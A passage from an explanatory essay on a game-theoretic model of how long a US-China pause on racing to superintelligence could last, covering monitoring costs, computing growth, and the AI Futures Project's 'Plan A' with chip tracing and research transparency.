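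If a full-speed takeoff by the leader carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, instead of the 75 percent in the main scenario, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. The date of 18.9 months therefore does not indicate how long a real treaty would last. The more general result, that the window shrinks as computing power grows, does not depend on the payoffs.

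### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and is six months behind | Never possible |
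| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never possible |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |

With cheaper monitoring, cooperation lasts until the pause is nearly over. After month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, so this threat no longer applies.

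Equal rivals find it harder to agree because neither has a lead that the other must first erase. A country that cheats is ahead from the first day, so Gan has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. A follower with as much computing power as the leader can close a six-month gap in only 4.4 months. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Both sides would accept that much only if monitoring cost less, and at half the cost an agreement could at least begin.

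Shared safety research helps by making the pause more valuable to both sides. In Gan's simulation, it lowers the chance of catastrophe with a three-year pause by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the 10 percent risk in the payoff table raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries then have slightly less reason to cheat and can accept slightly more monitoring, which together add more than six months.

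The follower's window sets the date the agreement ends in the main example because Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. But the leader's computing power also grows. If a secret advance by the leader becomes decisive once it equals the progress of the first 12 months of a full-speed takeoff, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and the agreement ends at month 12.4.

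### A test case: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes an agreement of this kind in detail. The group calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

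The governments would first find the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that they could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors could inspect them. Developing the equipment to monitor these centres would take another year or two.

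A five-year pause is two years longer than the one in Gan's main example. If we extend the main calibration to the end of the fifth year, the response window is about 1.1 months, and monitoring would have to cost less than a sixth of Gan's figure. Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about the plan, explain that the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers have not learned how to make AI reliably follow human intentions.

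But the window shrinks in Gan's model because a secret project's computing power grows as fast as everyone else's. Under Plan A, a secret project would have only the chips that inspectors had missed, and that stock would not grow if inspectors kept track of new chips. Suppose a hidden project has a tenth of the research computing power that a full-speed national programme starts with, and never gets more. By Gan's equations, it would need about four and a half years to make the progress that the national programme, with its growing stock of chips, would make in its first year.

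A country could instead seize the licensed data centres on its territory, where computing power may have grown a great deal. But it would have to expel the inspectors, so its rival would know immediately and have the whole window to respond. The rival could restart its own research or, as Fudenberg and Koh mention, sabotage or destroy the data centres. Plan A's chip controls would therefore prevent a country from advancing quickly in secret, provided that the tracing works as well as the group expects.

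### Does transparency give the lead away?

The plan also requires what the group calls total research transparency. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* explains that everybody could see nearly everything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay secret.

The post's author, who works at METR, recently took part in a review of the risks at several AI companies. METR had to explain in advance why each question was relevant, and the companies could remove information from the published results. With full transparency, outside researchers could look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about. They could also check whether a company was following a rule simply by looking at its work.

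The author concedes that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Its advantage in research methods would disappear, and the plan's limits on computing power would probably shrink the American advantage in chips as well. If the agreement then collapsed, the two countries would race from almost the same position, the situation in which teams are least careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

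Gan's equations allow a rough comparison of how transparency could shorten and prolong cooperation. If a 12-month lead is decisive, losing the lead moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to month 12.4. But transparency should also make monitoring cheaper. If it halved the cost, equal rivals could cooperate until about month 26, longer than the unequal rivals in the original example. If a six-month lead is decisive, the same reduction would let them cooperate until about month 11 instead of not at all. Nobody knows how much transparency would reduce monitoring costs, and open laboratories reveal little about a hidden one.

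The late collapse of a pause would be especially dangerous if computing power had kept growing. In Gan's model, a country that raced after a two-year pause would get through the takeoff period in 6.5 months instead of 18, and after a five-year pause in about one month. If computing power stopped growing altogether, the response window would stay at 12 months for as long as the pause lasted. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the scenario describes a variant that would restrict the supply of chips instead of building many more data centres. Algorithms would still improve, but more slowly, and the contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

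Restricting chips helps less if researchers find a much more efficient way to build AI. Plan A is meant to limit such discoveries and get most of its progress from additional computing power, but it also requires everyone to share what they find. Another participant in the discussion raised this problem with a different proposal, in which only approved American and Chinese researchers would have access to advanced AI research. Once both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could secretly run superintelligent AI. Plan A has the same weakness, because the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors could not trace might then be enough to run it.
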